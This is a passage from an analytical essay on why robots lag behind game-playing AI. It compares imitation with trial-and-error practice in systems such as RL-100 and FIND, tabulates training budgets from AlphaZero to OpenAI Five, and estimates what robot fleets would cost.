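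In seven of the eight tasks, the main reward came from a person pressing a key when the robot succeeded. The average success rate across tasks was 68% with the better of two imitation-only policies, 92% after learning from stored attempts, and 100% at the end. For box folding, the rates were 48%, 96% and 100%. The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test attempts, including 250 towel-folding attempts by one version. For a task with 50 successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as 94%. People supplied 12.5 hours of demonstrations, and the robots practised for about 85 hours over about 7,000 attempts.

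The trained robots also handled many changes, but some less well. A policy that had learned to pour nuts succeeded at pouring water in 90% of attempts. With a container of a new shape and size, it succeeded in only 60%, even after one to three hours of further training.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, tried to do without people to mark attempts and reset the scene. Their system, FIND, has eight tasks in reversible pairs, such as putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out. A general vision-language model lists the tasks that the current state of the table allows and picks one at random, with a probability proportional to the robot's recent failure rate on it. If three tasks are possible, with recent success rates of 90%, 60% and 50%, they are picked 10%, 40% and 50% of the time. After the attempt, the same model compares photographs from before and after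 to judge whether it worked.

The robot runs a fixed π0.5 policy. A small network learns corrections to its movements, and the robot uses a correction only if another network predicts that it will help. Over five runs, the success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and needed help with the scene 30 times, mostly because it had dropped an object in an awkward position.

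### Does imitation fit the verifiability claim?

Karpathy says that where a machine can't practise, progress depends on weaker means, including imitation. Two comparisons of imitation with practice support him. RL-100's policies went from 68% to 100% with practice, and FetchMan's improved with practice after more demonstrations had stopped helping.

His three conditions explain less well why robots had to imitate people, if checking is supposed to be the difficulty. Towel folding was RL-100's longest test, and a person watching gave the reward by pressing a key. At a second each, 7,000 such judgements would take about two hours, compared with 85 hours of robot time. FIND is stronger evidence because software made the judgements. On 100 pairs of photographs, the vision-language model that Fang and colleagues chose agreed with people every time, and four others agreed in 95 to 98% of cases.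 Yet the robot it supervised still failed in more than a quarter of attempts after practice. Most of the difficulty remained even with an almost faultless check, although these were simple table-top tasks and the model might have made more mistakes on a harder one, such as judging whether a shirt was well ironed.

Karpathy's other two conditions, that the task can be reset and that each attempt takes little time and effort, fit the history better. Researchers replaced trials with demonstrations because trials on a real robot are slow and random ones almost never succeed.

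Amin and colleagues state that a policy trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrations, a limit RL-100 calls the "imitation ceiling". The limit clearly applies to speed, since a policy that copies slow movements will be slow. But after practice, RL-100's robot pushed a T-shaped block into place 20 times while the expert who had recorded the demonstrations did so 17 times by teleoperation. The expert was steering a robot through a delay, which made them easier to outperform than a person using their own hands.

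The ceiling is also less strict than it sounds, because demonstrations vary in quality. Before practising a task, π∗0.6 learned from demonstrations in which about 30% of the actions were labelled good. A policy that follows the "good" label could do better than the average demonstrator, though it would still use movements that some demonstrator made.

Most cloned policies fall well short of human performance. People can put a ball in a basket nearly every time, but the best policy in Cowling's comparison succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts. In RL-100's imitation-only tests, the success rate for pouring was 48%. The policies failed because they drifted into situations that were missing from the recordings, which is the problem Ross and Bagnell described.

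What robots gain from practice has so far depended on what they had already learned from demonstrations. FIND assumes that its starting policy can attempt every task, and most of the help it needed came after failures that left objects in positions rare in its training data. Amin and colleagues describe their robot's exploration as largely greedy, relying on chance variation and human intervention to find new solutions. They expect this to work when the policy learned from demonstrations already acts sensibly.

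## How many trials game agents used and how many a robot can make

Robots learn from demonstrations partly because they can make so few trials of their own. RL-100's robots practised about 7,000 times across eight tasks, while AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself. If the number of trials explains why AI mastered games first, robots should catch up once they can make as many.

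### Training budgets

The table gives each budget in the unit its developers used, and the last column converts it into the time one machine would need running nonstop. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so 200 million frames come to about 38.5 days of play, the figure in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021). For board games and the first robot experiment, the conversion assumes one attempt every 30 seconds. That is fast for a robot, since RL-100's attempts took about 44 seconds each and FIND's about 47.

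| System | Budget in its own unit | One machine without pause |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network, 2015 | 200 million frames for each game | 39 days of play |
| Agent57, 2020 | 78 billion frames for its slowest game | 41 years of play |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 4.9 million games | 4.7 years at 30 seconds a game |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 42 years at 30 seconds a game |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million games | 23 years at 30 seconds a game |
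| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 20 years at 30 seconds a game |
| AlphaStar, December 2018 version | Up to 200 years of play for each agent | 200 years |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | About 45,000 years of play | 45,000 years |
| Rubik's cube hand, 2019 | About 13,000 simulated years | 13,000 years |
| Google's grasping arms, 2016 | 800,000 attempts | 9 months at 30 seconds an attempt |
| QT-Opt, 2018 | 580,000 attempts in about 800 robot-hours | 33 days |
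| RL-100 | About 7,000 attempts in 85 robot-hours | 3.5 days |

Silver and colleagues report the AlphaZero figures, and OpenAI (2019) reports the Dota 2 figure. The AlphaGo Zero figure is for the version that trained for three days. A later version trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

A robot that makes an attempt every 30 seconds without stopping makes about 1.05 million attempts a year, so it would need about 42 years to match the 44 million games used for chess. Real robots have been slower. QT-Opt's seven arms made 580,000 attempts in four months, or about 250,000 per arm per year. At that rate, one arm would need about 177 years.

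### Where the units mislead

An Atari program usually acts once every four frames, so the deep Q-network made 50 million decisions in its 200 million frames. Researchers also quote training budgets in steps, which gives a number four times smaller than the same budget in frames.

The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports that OpenAI's Dota 2 program plays 180 years of games a day, or 900 if each of the five bots is counted separately. Counting the bots separately would also raise the full total from 45,000 years to 225,000 for the same games.

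Gathering 45,000 years of play in ten months works out to about 54,000 times real time. OpenAI also reports an average of 250 years a day, which is about 91,000 times real time. The second figure is higher because the program trained for only 180 days of those ten months. Berner and colleagues attribute the remaining time to restarts and to going back to earlier versions.

Trials also differ in how much an agent can learn from them, so their number is only a rough guide to the amount of learning. A game of Go gave AlphaZero about 150 positions to learn from, each with a target from the search. A failed grasp gives a robot a few seconds of data and one negative result. If Dota 2 games lasted 45 minutes on average, 45,000 years of play would amount to about 525 million games, but each game has about 20,000 decisions.

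### What a fleet of robots could match

OpenAI ran each Dota 2 game at about half normal speed, because the same machines could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once. It needed roughly 180,000 simultaneous games to gather 250 years of play a day. AlphaZero's training games were not especially short either. It trained on Go for 34 hours, with 5,000 chips generating games, and each game took about 29 seconds of one chip's time on average. A chess game took about 3.7 seconds.

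So a chip took about as long to play an AlphaZero game of Go as a robot is assumed to take for one attempt. Software's main advantage was that OpenAI and DeepMind could run thousands of copies, which didn't break or need a person to reset them. But a company with 5,000 robot arms, each making an attempt every 30 seconds, could make as many attempts as AlphaZero played chess games (44 million) in about three days.

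Published experiments in which robots learn by trial have used few machines. Physical Intelligence used four robots in its shirt-folding tests, and another team used up to eight. Companies that collect robot data for other kinds of training work on a larger scale. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, a data company, collected more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot data in one year. Xiaomi's July 2026 model used a similar amount. About 50 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would produce 100,000 hours of data in a year. At 30 seconds an attempt, that is 12 million attempts, more than twice AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games.

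Those hours of data have not led robots to master any task, but this is weak evidence against the trial-count account. The companies collected the data as training material, so the robots were not improving through their own successes and failures. The hours also cover many tasks, whereas AlphaGo Zero played all its games to learn one.

We can roughly estimate the cost of running as many trials on robots as the game agents used by assuming that a robot rig costs $20,000, about the upper limit for ALOHA, and lasts a year. We also assume that each worker earns $20 an hour and looks after ten rigs.

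| Target | Rigs needed | Cost of rigs | Cost of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's chess games in one year | 42 | $0.8 million | $0.7 million |
| The same, at QT-Opt's actual pace | 177 | $3.5 million | $3.1 million |
| OpenAI Five's 45,000 years in ten months | 54,000 | $1.1 billion | $0.8 billion |

These sums leave out buildings, repairs and computing. They also assume that robots need little help, but how much they need depends on the task. FIND's robot needed help about every 12 minutes on simple table-top tasks, and HIL-SERL needed a person watching one robot throughout its training. With one person per rig, labor for the first row would cost $7.3 million.

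A well-funded robotics company could thus run as many trials as the board game agents used, but not as many as the Dota 2 agent or the Rubik's cube hand used. OpenAI itself wrote in 2019 that reinforcement learning's need for experience can be impractical to meet outside games and simulators.

### Learning Atari in two hours

These budgets depend on the method, and better methods may need far fewer trials. Agent57 used 41 years' worth of play to pass the human score in all 57 Atari games. Two years later, the program in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* did it with 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play.

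A harder test, Atari 100K, allows each program 100,000 steps per game, or about two hours of play. The human tester whose scores are the benchmark also practised for about two hours. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to beat the human score on average under this limit. It learns a compressed model of the game and searches ahead in it, much as AlphaZero searches using the real rules. EfficientZero beat the human in only 14 of the 26 games, but its median score was 116 on a scale where the human scores 100. The deep Q-network had a median of 96 after 500 times as much play.

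*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes a program, BBF, that reached a similar level without look-ahead search by learning more from each moment of play. BBF updates its parameters eight times every step, 32 times as often as the deep Q-network, which updated once every four steps. Training repeatedly on so little play tends to make a network fit its earliest experience too closely. BBF therefore resets part of its network at regular intervals, moves the rest halfway towards random values, and retrains on the stored play. It also learns to predict its own internal description of future screens, so it can learn even when the score doesn't change.

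BBF runs in about ten hours on half a graphics processor. In one comparison, Schwarzer and colleagues estimate that it matches the deep Q-network with 1/500 as much play. In another, they compare two hours of play with 256 hours, a factor of 128.

Its success has limits. No program has reached the human level in all 26 games with two hours of play, and the other 29 games in the full set are much harder. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that the 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory. The researchers who built the 390-million-frame program doubt that a program could learn anything meaningful in two hours of games like Montezuma's Revenge. The result is therefore strongest in games that give rewards often.

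In the one-against-one version of Dota 2, OpenAI (2018) found that a program rewarded only for winning learned about ten times more slowly than one with extra rewards. The slower program reached semi-professional level but remained weaker than OpenAI's best version.

Computing can replace some of the trials, but with diminishing returns. Feigenbaum and colleagues averaged the estimates of five BBF networks, which raised the typical score from 84 to 96 and used eight times as much computing. Enlarging a single network to about the same total size used 14 times as much computing and lowered the score to 72.

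Robots have also come to need less practice. QT-Opt took months of grasping, while HIL-SERL, with human help, needed about as much practice for most of its tasks as Atari 100K allows.

### Atari with a physical joystick

A robot playing Atari is as easy to score as a game program, but its trials are as slow as any physical trial. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Keen Technologies. Three small motors move an ordinary Atari joystick, which controls an emulator on a small computer, and a camera watches the screen. Square codes displayed beside the game tell the robot's software when it has gained or lost a point. The emulator supplies an exact score and restarts the game by itself, but the robot has to play in real time. It takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to what appears on the screen, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action.

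Making the robot durable took several redesigns. The plastic gears in the first motors wore out, and then the joystick wore out because the robot moved it too abruptly. The researchers switched to metal gears, smoothed the movements and added a safety reflex that briefly releases a motor when its current rises too high. The whole platform costs less than $1,000.

The program trained from scratch on six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, in runs of five and a half hours. It did four or five runs of each game and improved on all six. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. The experiment shows that a robot can learn by trial for days without help if software handles the scoring and resets. It does not show that the program played well, because Javed and colleagues measured average reward per step and did not compare the program with human players.

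When the researchers moved the trained policies to a second robot of the same design, all six did worse. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. Further training on the second robot improved performance in the two games where they tried it. This matters for the fleet calculation because a thousand robots differ slightly from one another, unlike copies of a simulator, so what one robot learns is less useful to the others. However, practising on many robots might also teach a policy to cope with the differences.

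The robot's joystick was already in place. Carmack, quoted in Notes by Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*, suggests that anyone who expects human-level robots soon try a harder test, asking a humanoid to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game.

### Moravec's paradox

People can usually pick up an unfamiliar mug on the first attempt, so a lack of trials cannot be the only difference between people and robots. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was far easier to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests like an adult than to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, because animals have been evolving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. On this view, chess seems hard to people only because they did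 not evolve to play it.

A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 waking hours by the age of four. If the child handled something every 30 seconds, that would be about 2.1 million attempts, more than Google's robot arms made but only a twentieth of the number of chess games AlphaZero played. According to Scientific American, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the largest language models. His comparison counts everything that reaches the eyes, much of it repetitive, rather than the child's attempts to do things.

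Evolution cannot have supplied finished skills in much detail, because the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, or about 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. Evolution may instead have supplied a good way of learning and a body that makes learning easier. Skin senses pressure and slipping across the whole hand, and soft fingers adapt to an object's shape, so a slightly wrong grip often still works.

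Teleoperation suggests that the robot's body is not the main obstacle in many tasks. A person can steer a two-armed robot through folding a shirt or inserting a battery, often without feeling what the grippers touch, while a trained policy controlling the same hardware fails more often. Human skill therefore makes up for poor hands and missing touch, at least in the tasks that researchers have chosen to demonstrate. The recordings rarely include tasks that people cannot do through the robot, so they provide little evidence about those tasks.

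Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that the material used to train large vision-language models amounts to about 100,000 years when words and images are converted into time. By comparison, 100,000 hours of robot data is only about 11 years. The two kinds of year aren't equivalent, since reading and moving objects teach different things. Goldberg argues that conventional engineering can help close the data gap. CITRIS's *Robot butlers on the horizon* also lists dexterity among the challenges he sees.

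### If robot trials become cheap

The trial-count account predicts that AI would then master handling objects as it mastered Go. Robots would improve steadily as fleets grew, starting with tasks that have short attempts. It would make little difference whether a sensor or a person judged the result.

If Moravec's explanation is right, making trials easier to run would help less. Robots would still need far more attempts than people for each new object, and more practice would eventually stop helping where the hands or the sense of touch are inadequate. A useful test is to have a person try the task by steering the same robot. If practice brings robots up to that person's level but no further, the robot's body is probably the limit. RL-100's robot outperformed its teleoperator on one task, but a delay in the controls had handicapped the person.

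If the verifiability claim is right, robots should improve faster at tasks that are easy to check. They would soon learn to push a plug into a socket, because a sensor can detect whether it went in, but would take longer to learn to tidy a room to someone's taste, because a person would have to look at each result.

Under the price assumptions above, a $20,000 rig that makes 1.05 million attempts in its year of use costs about 2 cents an attempt. At $20 an hour, a person's judgement costs the same if it takes a little over 3 seconds, so checking becomes the larger expense when judgements take longer than that. Pressing a key after watching a towel being folded takes less time, but inspecting an ironed shirt takes more. If the rig cost $2,000, a judgement lasting a third of a second would cost as much as the attempt.
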